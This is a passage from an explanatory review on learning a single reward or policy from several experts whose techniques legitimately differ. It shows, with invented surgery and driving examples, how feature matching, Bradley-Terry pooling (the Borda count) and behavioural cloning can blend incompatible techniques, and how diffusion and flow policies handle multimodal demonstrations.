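# Learning one reward from experts who legitimately disagree on technique

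## Background: rewards learned from experts, and disagreement that is not error

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a person's goal from their actions or preferences so that a machine can pursue it. The person is often an expert, such as a surgeon operating through a robot, a driver in a car fitted with sensors, or a clinician who rates answers. One expert rarely supplies enough data, so engineers pool data from several, and the usual methods treat it as though it came from one person with one goal and one way of reaching it. But competent experts may use different techniques. For example, two surgeons may remove the same organ by different routes that are both sound, while a mixture of the two routes may be unsound.

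### Rewards from demonstrations

A *reward* is a function that scores states, actions or outcomes, and a learning system tries to make its total score as high as possible. Some tasks have an obvious reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of chess, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Most practical tasks have no obvious reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where a simple hand-written reward will often produce behaviour that scores well without doing what the designer wanted.

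The alternative is to start from a *demonstration*, an expert's performance of the task recorded as a sequence of situations and actions. The quickest way to use demonstrations is direct imitation, or behavioural cloning. The engineer fits a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions in each situation, to the recordings. The policy learns what the expert did in similar situations, and the engineer doesn't need to know why the expert did it or whether it was a good idea.

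Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, first looks for a reward that would explain the demonstrated behaviour, then trains a policy to maximise that reward. This indirect approach can help when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" were disabled. A policy from an imitation method then failed completely, while training on a reward designed to carry over to new conditions produced a crawling gait. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn which routes travellers prefer, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

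To get from behaviour back to a reward, one has to assume something about how people act on the rewards they have. Assuming that experts always choose the best action is too strict, since a single odd move would then rule out the true reward. The standard assumption is softer: the expert chooses better actions exponentially more often. In the form that *Showing versus Doing* (2026) gives,

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / λ)

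Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the expert can expect after taking action a in situation s and acting well from then on, and the sum runs over every available action a′. λ, usually called the temperature, controls how reliably the expert chooses the better action. Suppose two actions differ in value by one unit. The expert takes the better one about 98% of the time at λ = 0.25, 73% at λ = 1, and 56% at λ = 4.

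A popular variant, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, applies the same idea to whole demonstrations, so that the probability of a demonstration grows exponentially with its total reward. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) explains how to fit the reward. The algorithm describes each demonstration by features, which in surgery might be speed, force and distance from an organ, and adjusts the weight on each feature until the behaviour that the reward predicts has the same average features as the demonstrations. If several people gave the demonstrations, the average combines all of their features.

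This rule does not determine a single reward. Rawat and Rust show that one can always take the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities, call that the reward, and fit the behaviour perfectly, but that reward predicts badly what the person would do in other situations. The rule also does not specify where the randomness in choices comes from. Economists, who arrived at the same formula independently, usually assume that people always choose the best action and only look erratic because the observer cannot see everything they see. One early branch of inverse reinforcement learning treats the same randomness as the expert's error.

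### Rewards from comparisons

Some tasks are too difficult for people to demonstrate, such as moving a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's, but people can still say which of two attempts they prefer. A *preference comparison* is a judgement that one performance or answer is better than another. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and the contractors took three to five seconds to judge the average pair. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Developers have since used the same approach to train language models on human judgements of their answers.

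The usual assumption about comparisons is the Bradley-Terry rule, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r is the reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also gives an older form that is easier to picture. Every item has a hidden strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together, so an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. Only the gap counts. Adding ten points to every item changes nothing.

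Neither formula has a term for who is choosing. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the standard Bradley-Terry rule assumes all raters share one preference mechanism, although real raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. A common fix gives each rater a reliability number that multiplies the difference in reward between two items. A rater with a high number nearly always picks the item with the higher reward, and one with a number near zero guesses. This handles careless raters well enough, but as long as the numbers are positive, the model assumes that every rater favors the same item in each pair. It therefore cannot treat two surgeons who firmly prefer opposite approaches as both reliable.

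### Five reasons why two experts' data differ

The simplest reason for disagreement is that raters sometimes make a slip of the hand or lose attention, even on easy questions. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random.

Most of the research has studied unequal skill. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) attributes the differences between demonstrators to limited skill, limited resources or corrupted data. According to *REALM* (2026), behavioural cloning treats all demonstrators as equally expert, and the policy gets worse when some are not. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by assigning each demonstrator a probability that any one of their recorded actions came from the optimal policy. It assumes that all other actions came from a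 suboptimal policy shared by all demonstrators. This approach suits data from novices and veterans, but it assumes a single optimal policy, so it can only represent a fully competent demonstrator with a different technique as partly incompetent.

Experts may also have different information. If a driver brakes for a child on the pavement whom the car's sensors missed, the recording shows no reason to brake. Rawat and Rust treat this as normal in such data. In their account, people in the same recorded situation typically choose differently, so the model has to include something that the person sees and the observer does not.

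Experts may also differ because they faced different cases. *A review of research on driving styles and road safety* (Sagberg, Selpi and colleagues, 2015) defines driving style as a habitual way of driving and excludes behaviour that the road and traffic alone determine. *Characterisation of motorway driving style using naturalistic driving data* (Itkonen, Lehtonen and Selpi, 2020) cites a Swedish study in which 12 drivers covered a set route with five types of road. The type of road had the largest effect on how they drove, followed by the identity of the driver.

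The remaining reason is *technique*, a coherent way of doing a task. Disagreement is legitimate when two competent experts differ in technique and the difference is not explained by error, lesser skill or missing information. Disagreement that comes from any of the other four reasons is not legitimate. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık et al., 2021) gives an example of a choice with no single right answer. A robot has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit but is full, so other fruit may fall. The top shelf has some space but holds cooked meals, and the bottom shelf has plenty of room but is for toys. People disagree about the best shelf, and their answers form separate clusters. Each cluster of behaviour is a *mode*. Passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right are also separate modes.

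Some researchers doubt that skilled people differ much. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that optimal policies vary little in most environments, because there are far fewer ways to solve a problem optimally than to solve it moderately well. That is plausible for the software agents in its experiments, which all pursued one fixed score. The argument is weaker when people are still trying to find out what the score should be, because the optimal choice depends on the score. For example, the best shelf for a banana depends on how much a fallen apple matters.

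### Why recordings seldom show the reason

In an invented example, two surgeons remove gallbladders with the same model of robot, which records video and instrument positions. Surgeon A cuts with a heated instrument and stays at least five millimetres from the bile duct, because heat spreads. Surgeon B uses cold scissors, so there is no heat to allow for, and often works two millimetres from the duct. Both have good results. In one recording, Surgeon B comes within two millimetres of the duct. The same instrument positions could result from a slip of the hand, poor training, a scan that showed B exactly where the duct ran, scar tissue that closed off every other route in this patient, or B's usual technique.

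More data would help identify some causes of disagreement between surgeons. Slips should not recur in a steady pattern, and comparing similar patients accounts for much of the difference in cases. Skill and technique are harder to tell apart because both are stable across a surgeon's recordings. Outcomes from enough patients could separate them, and so could asking the surgeons, but recordings usually include neither the outcomes nor the surgeons' explanations. Confusing skill with technique is a serious mistake here, because a system that learned A's choice of instrument and B's choice of distance would do what neither surgeon would.

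On the road, the matching quantity is the time gap, the number of seconds between a car and the one in front. A driver who stays one second behind may have drifted closer without noticing, may judge distances badly, may be able to see past the car ahead to an empty road, or may be in dense traffic where someone fills every longer gap. The driver may also follow closely out of habit, alert and ready to overtake. To make 76 Swedish drivers comparable, Itkonen and colleagues kept only motorway driving, excluded everything recorded under cruise control and required at least 135 minutes from each person. Even then, a short gap had no single meaning, because it was associated partly with harsh acceleration and partly with a largely separate habit of driving fast and changing lanes often.

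Testing the driver's skill would not settle it either. Science Serving Society, a traffic safety website, distinguishes driver performance (what a driver can do) from driver behaviour (what the driver actually does). A simulator can measure performance but not behaviour. Sagberg and colleagues add that style depends partly on skill, so the two are not clearly distinct. Some driving styles are also dangerous, so a habit is not defensible merely because it is stable.

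More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward, given a suitable planner. The planner is whatever turns a person's wishes into actions, including their biases. For example, someone who pursues a goal competently acts exactly like someone who wants the opposite and gets every decision backwards. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because the absurd pairings of reward and planner are about as simple as the sensible one, or simpler. Inferring a reward therefore requires assumptions about what people want or how well they plan, and these cannot come from observation alone. In practice everybody makes such assumptions, and they are mostly harmless, but with several experts they decide the outcome. An analyst makes one whether they classify Surgeon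 B as less skilled or as using a second technique.

One person can use several techniques. Myers and colleagues note that a usually timid driver can drive more aggressively when in a hurry, and Sagberg and colleagues allow for drivers with a repertoire of styles. Itkonen and colleagues cite studies of car-following in which behaviour varied more within a single driver's trip than between drivers. Although part of that variation may come from the models, which they consider too crude to capture one driver faithfully, knowing who made a recording does not reliably identify the technique in it.

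### Three ways to handle several experts

Averaging fits one reward or policy to the pooled data of all experts. Clustering sorts experts or demonstrations into groups and learns a reward for each group. Conditioning gives the reward or policy an extra input specifying whose technique, or which style, to follow. Liu and colleagues describe the choice in statistical terms, saying that one has to decide before fitting anything whether the target is an average reward, a subgroup's or an individual's. Averaging is the default, but it may give the most weight to the expert who supplied the most recordings, because the standard fitting procedure, as Kim and colleagues observe, tends to give high reward to whatever occurs often in the data, good or not.

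Merging experts by any of these methods raises two questions. The first is what happens to the safety margin, the distance from a harmful outcome, whether in millimetres from a duct or seconds behind a car. Surgeon A's five millimetres and Surgeon B's two are each safe with the right instrument, but it is far from clear whether three and a half would be safe. The second is who is responsible when a machine injures someone using a technique that no expert practised or approved.

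## Theory: what a single reward does when experts differ

When engineers pool data from several experts, the fitting procedure has to turn their disagreement into one set of scores. Engineers seldom choose the rule for doing this, because it comes with the method. Methods that learn from demonstrations match averages across the pooled data, while methods that learn from comparisons in effect treat each comparison as a vote.

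### Demonstrations: matching the average

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave feature matching its present form. Write f(ζ) for the feature totals of a demonstration ζ, and θ·f(ζ) for its reward, where θ lists the weights. The method looks for a probability distribution over behaviours that satisfies

Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃

where f̃ is the average of the features over all the demonstrations. Many distributions do so. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, which is the one least committed to any particular behaviour beyond what the averages require. The result is the familiar exponential rule,

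P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. Nothing about the demonstrations enters the fit except f̃, so two sets of demonstrations with the same averages give the same reward, however many people or techniques lie behind them.

Take two invented drivers with equal amounts of recorded driving. One keeps a gap of 1.0 second behind the car in front and the other keeps 2.5 seconds, and each varies around that habit with a standard deviation of 0.1. An engineer builds the reward from two features, the gap g and its square. The fit then has to match the mean gap, 1.75 seconds, and the variance, which is 0.1² + 0.75² = 0.5725. The highest-entropy distribution with a given mean and variance is a bell curve, so the result is a bell curve centred on 1.75 with a standard deviation of about 0.76. The reward is its exponent:

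r(g) = −(g − 1.75)² / (2 × 0.5725)

A system that maximises this reward keeps a gap of 1.75 seconds, which is seven and a half standard deviations from either driver's habit. A system that samples from the bell curve is worse, because its gap falls below 0.8 seconds about 10% of the time, against about 1% in the data, and below half a second about 5% of the time, which the drivers practically never do. (These figures ignore that a gap cannot be negative.) Fitting a single reward treats the difference between the two drivers as random error by one driver.

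If the first driver provides three quarters of the data, the peak shifts to about 1.4 seconds, although neither driver has changed.

Adding the cube and fourth power of the gap as features helps, because the reward can then have two peaks, one near each habit. But a technique usually consists of several choices that have to fit together, and the engineer needs to know in advance which combinations matter. Surgeon A uses a heated instrument five millimetres from the bile duct, and Surgeon B uses cold scissors at two. If their recordings are reduced to two yes-or-no features, "heated" and "five millimetres", and each surgeon provides half of the data, both features average one half. The least committed distribution with those averages gives each of the four combinations a probability of 25%, so a quarter of the operations would use heat two millimetres from the duct. The fitted reward is zero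 everywhere, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* mentions as the trivial reward that can explain any behaviour. A third feature, "heated at two millimetres", would fix the fit completely, because its average in the data is zero.

If an expert's true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, behaviour that matches the expert's average features also earns the same average reward. Ziebart and colleagues point out that this holds whatever the weights are, so it extends to several experts with different weights. By each driver's own standard, the sampled behaviour scores exactly as well as the pooled recordings do, so it is no worse than a ride with one of the two drivers picked by a coin toss. The guarantee doesn't cover a crash risk that rises steeply below 0.8 seconds, which is not a weighted sum of the gap and its square, or the danger of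 heat near the duct, which is not a sum of "heated" and "five millimetres".

### Comparisons: the Borda count

For comparisons, the central result comes from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They study hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's answer but that the reward model does not receive as input. The rater's identity is the obvious case. They prove that fitting the Bradley-Terry rule to pooled answers ranks the options by their Borda count, a voting score named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. The Borda count of an option a is

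BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ p(a, b)

where A is the list of options, the sum runs over every option b on it, and p(a, b) is the share of pooled answers that prefer a to b. In other words, it is the option's average win rate. The theorem is that the fitted reward of a exceeds that of b exactly when BC(a) exceeds BC(b).

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short version of the proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the best fit, the slope of the error with respect to each option's reward is zero, so the average win rate that the model predicts for an option must equal its average win rate in the data. The predicted rate rises with the option's reward, so ranking options by reward gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate in the data. As with demonstrations, the fit reproduces an average across experts but not their individual preferences. The theorem assumes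 unlimited data and a reward model that can give every option its own score. Halpern and colleagues trace the key identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

With only two options, the Borda count is a majority vote. Suppose that all experts score a careful technique 0. 60% mildly prefer a brisk technique and score it 1, while the other 40% think it dangerous and score it −10. If every expert always picks the option they score higher, the brisk technique wins 60% of the comparisons. To reproduce that win rate under the Bradley-Terry rule, the fitted reward must be ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher for the brisk technique than for the careful one. But the brisk technique's mean utility is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, against 0 for the careful one. If the minority's score were −1,000, the data and the fitted reward would be the same.

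Training then widens the lead. In the usual set-up, a system chooses an option with a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(strength × reward), where strength is how hard the training pushes towards high reward. If the two techniques start out equally likely, the system uses the brisk technique in 60% of operations at a strength of 1 and in 98% at a strength of 10. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) notes that without any pull back towards the starting behaviour, training selects the option with the highest Borda score.

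The mean of −3.4 may not be the right measure. It treats one expert's 10 as comparable with another's 1, and Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If experts who call a technique "dangerous" are making a claim about complication rates, one group is wrong about a fact, and hospital records would settle the matter better than a mean or a vote. But a lead of 0.41 gives nobody a reason to check those records, because it would be the same if the 40% had only a slight preference.

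### The result depends on the list of options

If we add a third, clumsy technique that all the experts rank below the careful one, the careful technique gets the highest average win rate, even though no expert has changed their mind. The brisk group ranks the three as brisk, careful, clumsy, and the other group ranks them as careful, clumsy, brisk. The brisk technique still wins 60% of its comparisons, but the careful one now wins 40% of those against the brisk one and all of those against the clumsy one, an average of 70%.

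*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same numbers, with five people ranking colours, to argue against the Borda count. Three of the five put blue first, yet red wins by 7 points to 6. That result looks odd for choosing a favourite colour but rather sensible for choosing a surgical technique, since nobody ranks red last. Halpern and colleagues say the rule generally favours broadly acceptable options over polarising ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the corresponding weakness that the rule can override an intense majority in favour of a widely acceptable second choice.

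This protection is unreliable, though, because it depends on the clumsy technique being on the list. If a slightly worse copy of the brisk technique takes its place, the brisk technique wins 80% of its comparisons and the careful one wins 40%. This matters in practice because recordings and generated answers contain many near-duplicates, and the number of each kind depends largely on how the data happened to be collected. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each option by how much of the space of possible options it represents, though someone still has to decide when two techniques count as close.

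Cleaning the data also changes the voting rule, and can therefore decide which technique a robot learns. Many developers take a majority vote on each pair and discard the minority answers as noise. Halpern and colleagues note that this turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat in a majority vote. With the clumsy technique on the list, the brisk technique beats both of the others, so it wins again. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) summarises a similar 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues, that reward learning follows pairwise majorities if a single rater labels each pair.

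### What experts can say about a blend

One large advantage of comparisons over demonstrations is that experts can judge techniques they would never use. Suppose the surgeons are also shown a blend that combines heat with a two-millimetre distance. Half of them prefer A's technique and half prefer B's, but when either is compared with the blend, 95% of answers favour the surgeon's technique. The fitted reward is then equal for A's and B's techniques and ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 lower for the blend. Pooling the answers preserves the blend's low ranking because the experts agree on it. The demonstrations held no such evidence, since neither surgeon had ever performed the blend, and its absence counts against it only if some feature distinguishes it from the techniques they did perform.

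Somebody therefore has to think of the blend and show it to the experts. For options that nobody has compared, the reward model extrapolates from features, and the extrapolation can be wrong even where the experts are unanimous. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies rewards that are weighted sums of features, to which the Borda theorem does not apply. It proves that such a reward can rank one option above another even when every rater prefers the other.

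The problem can arise from a missing feature alone. Suppose every surgeon prefers the heated instrument at five millimetres, because it stops bleeding, and cold scissors at two. If the reward has one weight for heat and one for distance, the same weight on heat applies at both distances. If three quarters of the comparisons were about work at five millimetres, the best fit scores the heated instrument ln(3) ≈ 1.1 higher than the scissors at every distance, even at two millimetres, where all the surgeons prefer the scissors. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have since extended this failure of unanimity to richer kinds of reward. Dong and colleagues credit Hollender and Kraiczy with a reweighting of the fit that prevents it.

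### When pooling is harmless, and when no method can succeed

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which pooling does no harm. Each rater's utility for an option is the average utility plus a deviation. If the deviations are independent across options and have the same distribution for every option, the fitted reward ranks the options by average utility, except under some unusual distributions. Careless slips and idiosyncratic tastes come close to meeting this condition.

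Differences in technique generally don't. In the 60/40 example, the experts agree exactly on the careful technique but differ by eleven points on the brisk one. Deviations also tend to be correlated, because a surgeon who dislikes one manoeuvre near the duct probably dislikes others that use the same instrument.

Pooling can fail even when the majority is right about every pair. In an example from the same paper, option a is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, option b is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and option c is worth 2 to everybody. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers the option with the higher average in every pair. But because 90% of people prefer b to c, b has a Borda count of 0.60, against 0.57 for a, so the fitted reward ranks b first.

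Pooling preferences can underrate a controversial option as well as overrate one. A small simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows underrating. Options lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and each option's average utility equals its position. All raters agree about options below 0.8. Above 0.8, an option is worth twice its position to half of the raters and nothing to the other half. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda count and departed from the average utilities. The Borda count ranks the disputed options alongside undisputed ones worth only about 0.35 to 0.45, even though the disputed options have the highest average utility.

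Raters' choices are also not always enough to determine which option has the higher average value. Suppose option a is worth 0 to everyone. In one world, option b is worth 3 to half of the raters and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. In another, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, for an average of −1. If raters always choose the option they value more, their answers split evenly in both worlds, so any algorithm must produce the same reward in both, however much data it has, and is wrong in at least one.

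The proof assumes that raters always choose the technique they prefer. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) instead assumes that each person answers by their own Bradley-Terry rule. Mild preferences then produce less consistent answers than strong ones, so the answers carry information about how strong the preferences are. In the 60/40 example, the mild majority would choose the brisk technique only 73% of the time, and the alarmed minority almost never would. The brisk technique would therefore win 44% of comparisons, and its fitted reward would drop to 0.25 below the careful one's. This only partly solves the problem, because if the majority's preference were 2 instead of 1, the brisk technique would win 53% of comparisons despite a mean utility of −2.8.

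Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that a method delivers, with all utilities between 0 and 1. If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many options. β is the reciprocal of the temperature λ, so a high β means reliable choices. The pooled reward's distortion is at most the square of this number. At β = 1, the bounds are 1.08 and 1.17, so pooling costs little. At β = 10, they are 5 and 25. Decisive experts are thus the harder case, which is awkward, because decisiveness is what one normally looks for in an expert. These bounds describe a system that is free to choose any option. If training must also keep it close to its earlier behaviour, the pooled reward's distortion can grow exponentially with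 β, because the fit may have been accurate only on pairs that hardly matter to the final choice.

Much of this pessimism comes from assuming that answers are anonymous and that each person gives only one. Halpern and colleagues survey results showing that two comparisons per rater, or asking for the best of three options, are enough to recover the population's mix of preferences, given some assumptions about its structure. The time a rater takes to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel. A surgical project has a few experts who each give many answers under their own names, so it could collect this information with little extra effort. Another approach keeps a single model but learns a distribution of scores for each option, which shows where raters disagree.

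### Disagreement that no single reward can fit

Unlike in the cases so far, the experts' pooled answers may not form a ranking that a single reward could express. Suppose three surgeons rank techniques X, Y and Z, from best to worst, as XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Then two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. This is a Condorcet cycle, and it arises even though each surgeon's own ranking is consistent. The best single reward scores all three techniques equally, as it would if the surgeons had no preferences. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses such cycles to separate preferences that a reward model can represent from those it can't. An option that beats every other by majority always exists when there is no cycle, and may still exist when there is one.

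Dong and colleagues connect this to the choice of features by splitting a reward model's avoidable error exactly into two parts: information lost because the features treat different options as identical, and disagreement that remains visible but no single reward can fit. Richer features tend to shrink the first part and enlarge the second. In experiments on synthetic data and three sets of real preferences, about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

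That optimum is worrying for techniques because coarse features reduce visible disagreement by making different techniques look alike, which is how heat ended up two millimetres from the duct. A reward model that distinguishes the techniques may well be safer, even if it fits slightly worse.

Nash learning gives up on a single reward and trains a policy directly on the pooled comparisons, so that no other policy's output would be preferred to its own more than half the time. For the three surgeons, the trained policy picks a technique at random, each a third of the time. It always picks a whole technique, which is better than a blend. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the lowest distortion possible in their setting. However, it doesn't help the alarmed 40%, because when one technique beats every other in a majority of comparisons, the policy always picks it.

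### Experts who answer with the result in mind

All of this assumes honest answers, but a Borda count gives people a reason to misstate their preferences. In the example with the clumsy technique, the careful one wins by 70% to 60%. Experts who favour the brisk technique can reverse this by claiming to prefer the clumsy technique to the careful one. If slightly more than a third of them do so, the careful technique falls below 60% and the brisk one wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues count this incentive among the main consequences of their theorem. Demonstrations create the same incentive. A driver who prefers a gap of 2.5 seconds and knows that the other driver keeps 1.0 has a reason to demonstrate 4.0, which brings the average to 2.5.

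Raters can manipulate methods other than the Borda count. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves this for two methods designed for raters with diverse preferences. With one of them, a single dishonest rater can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

Any method that fully removes raters' incentive to misreport can do k times worse than the optimum, where k is the number of raters. This follows from a classic theorem about voting, by which any such method either follows one fixed rater or always chooses between the same two options.

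Their partial remedy fits a separate reward for each rater and takes the median weight on each feature, with an allowance for uncertainty. A median limits what exaggeration can achieve, but taking it feature by feature can recreate the blending problem. If three surgeons each have a different pair of three habits, the median surgeon has all three, though none of the real surgeons does. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead attaches costs to the answers, set so that answering honestly is in each rater's interest. These theorems describe what could happen and don't establish that surgeons or drivers behave this way. The risk of exaggeration seems larger if the experts will later have to work with the machine.

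### The best case for averaging

Pooling has worked at scale on a real task. Ziebart and colleagues fitted one "collective utility function" to over 100,000 miles of driving recorded from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route actually driven, compared with 72% for a model that chose the fastest route. The method suits routes because drivers want roughly the same things from a road and every route the model can produce is a real one.

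A compromise can also be what everyone would choose. If each driver minds a departure from their own habit in proportion to its square, a steady gap of 1.75 seconds gives each of them a penalty of 0.56, while alternating between the two habits gives each about 1.1, so both prefer the middle. This argument holds only when the middle is safe, so it applies better to following distance than to passing an obstacle on the left or right.

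The strongest consideration in choosing between one reward and separate rewards is statistical. Park and colleagues describe a trade-off between bias, which comes from treating different people as one, and variance, which comes from learning each person's reward from little data. Suppose two drivers prefer following gaps of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds. Each has five recordings, and single recordings vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. Estimating each driver's preference separately gives a typical error of 0.22 seconds, while pooling their data gives 0.19, so pooling is more accurate for both drivers. If they instead prefer gaps of 1.0 and 2.5 seconds, the error from pooling rises to 0.77 seconds, while the error from separate estimates stays at 0.22.

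## Robot experiments: imitating two right ways of doing a task

Roboticists have worked for years on training policies to copy the whole range of what experts do. This is one way to avoid forcing several experts into a single reward, because it needs no reward.

### An obstacle with a way round on either side

Suppose that some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others pass it on the right. The simplest form of behavioural cloning chooses the policy π that minimises the expected squared error,

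E ‖π(o) − a‖²

where o is the observation, meaning whatever the sensors report, and a is the action that the demonstrator took. For any given observation, the lowest squared error comes from the average of the demonstrated actions. If half of the drivers pass one metre to the left of the obstacle's centre and half pass one metre to the right, the average is zero and the policy drives into the obstacle. More demonstrations don't help, because their average is zero too.

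Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, gave an early general account of this failure. They treat imitation as bringing the policy's distribution of behaviour, q, as close as possible to the demonstrators' distribution, p. What the policy learns then depends on how one measures closeness. The forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a))

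This is an average over the demonstrators' actions. It is infinite if the demonstrators ever do something that the policy never does, but it has no explicit penalty for actions that no demonstrator took. The best policy therefore covers every mode and, if it can't do that otherwise, the space between them as well. Behavioural cloning minimises this divergence, and squared error is the special case in which the policy is a bell curve of fixed width. The reverse KL divergence swaps the two distributions:

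D(q‖p) = Σ q(a) log(q(a) / p(a))

This is an average over the policy's own actions. It is infinite if the policy ever does something the demonstrators never do, but leaving out one of their modes increases it only a little.

Suppose that the paths on each side of the obstacle vary with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and that the policy is a bell curve of the same width. The forward divergence is about 49 for a policy aimed at the obstacle and 99 for one that always passes on the left, so the best fit hits the obstacle. The reverse divergence is about 43 for the policy aimed at the obstacle and ln(2) ≈ 0.69 for one that always passes on the left. It is also 0.69 for always passing on the right, so which side the policy takes depends on where training starts. If three quarters of the recordings pass on the left, the reverse divergence is 0.29 for the left and 1.39 for the right, so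 the side with more recordings is the better fit.

Ke and colleagues confirmed the pattern on very small problems. In one, the expert played actions a and b equally often and never played c, and the learner had to choose between always playing a, always playing b, and playing a mixture that included c. The mixture had the lowest forward divergence, and always playing a had the lowest reverse divergence. On a three-by-three grid with an undesirable centre square, minimising the reverse divergence produced one of the demonstrated routes, while minimising the forward divergence produced a path between them.

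Their larger tests, on simulated walking and reaching robots, did not bear on the question because the demonstrations came from a software policy with a single mode. The reverse divergence is also hard to minimise in practice, because one has to use only a sample of the demonstrators' behaviour to estimate how likely they were to do whatever the policy does. Ke and colleagues warn that this may take exponentially many samples.

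Both divergences are zero if the policy matches the demonstrators exactly. The choice between them matters only because the policy is a single bell curve, which can't exactly match demonstrations with two peaks. Robotics has since largely moved to policies that can, in principle.

### How diffusion and flow policies choose an action

A flow policy turns random noise into an action in small steps. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, describe the usual recipe. In training, the algorithm draws noise z from a standard bell curve and mixes it with a demonstrated action a,

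I_t = t a + (1 − t) z

so that t = 0 gives pure noise and t = 1 gives the action. A neural network b sees the mixture, the value of t and the observation, and learns by squared error to predict the direction a − z. To act, the policy draws fresh noise and follows the predicted directions,

da_t/dt = b_t(a_t | o), starting from a_0 = z

until t reaches 1. Pan and colleagues used nine steps. The "action" is usually a chunk, a short sequence of movements that the robot carries out before it looks again. Diffusion policies differ in the details but also start from noise and remove it gradually.

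Squared error works here even though it failed at the obstacle. When t is small, the mixture is nearly all noise, and the best prediction points between left and right. As t grows, the mixture shows which side it is closer to, so the predictions separate and the action ends up on one side. For a given observation, the side depends only on the starting noise.

*MARS Policy* (Jia, An and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a two-dimensional navigation task with four demonstrated routes. A flow policy reproduced the variety of routes. A deterministic policy, which started from the robot's recent movements instead of noise, tended to follow only one route and sometimes hit obstacles because it averaged several. The paper also points out that a policy has to choose between routes only at junctions, which are a small part of each route.

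### What the benchmarks were testing

Pan and colleagues used 28 common benchmarks to test whether diffusion and flow policies do well because they capture several modes, as many researchers had assumed. They suspected that earlier comparisons had unfairly given flow policies better network designs than regression policies, so they trained both kinds with the same networks. Flow beat regression by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that need high precision. There was no substantial gap on Push-T, which researchers had long used as an example of a task with several modes. In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target and can often go either way round.

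They then looked for the modes directly by drawing many actions from the flow policy at states where several actions should be equally good, such as a symmetrical position in Push-T. The actions formed a single cluster. Next, they replaced the sampled action with an average over 64 noise draws. Averaging should make a policy that chooses between left and right fail badly, but success fell from 97% to 95% on Push-T and from 80% to 76% on a hard insertion task.

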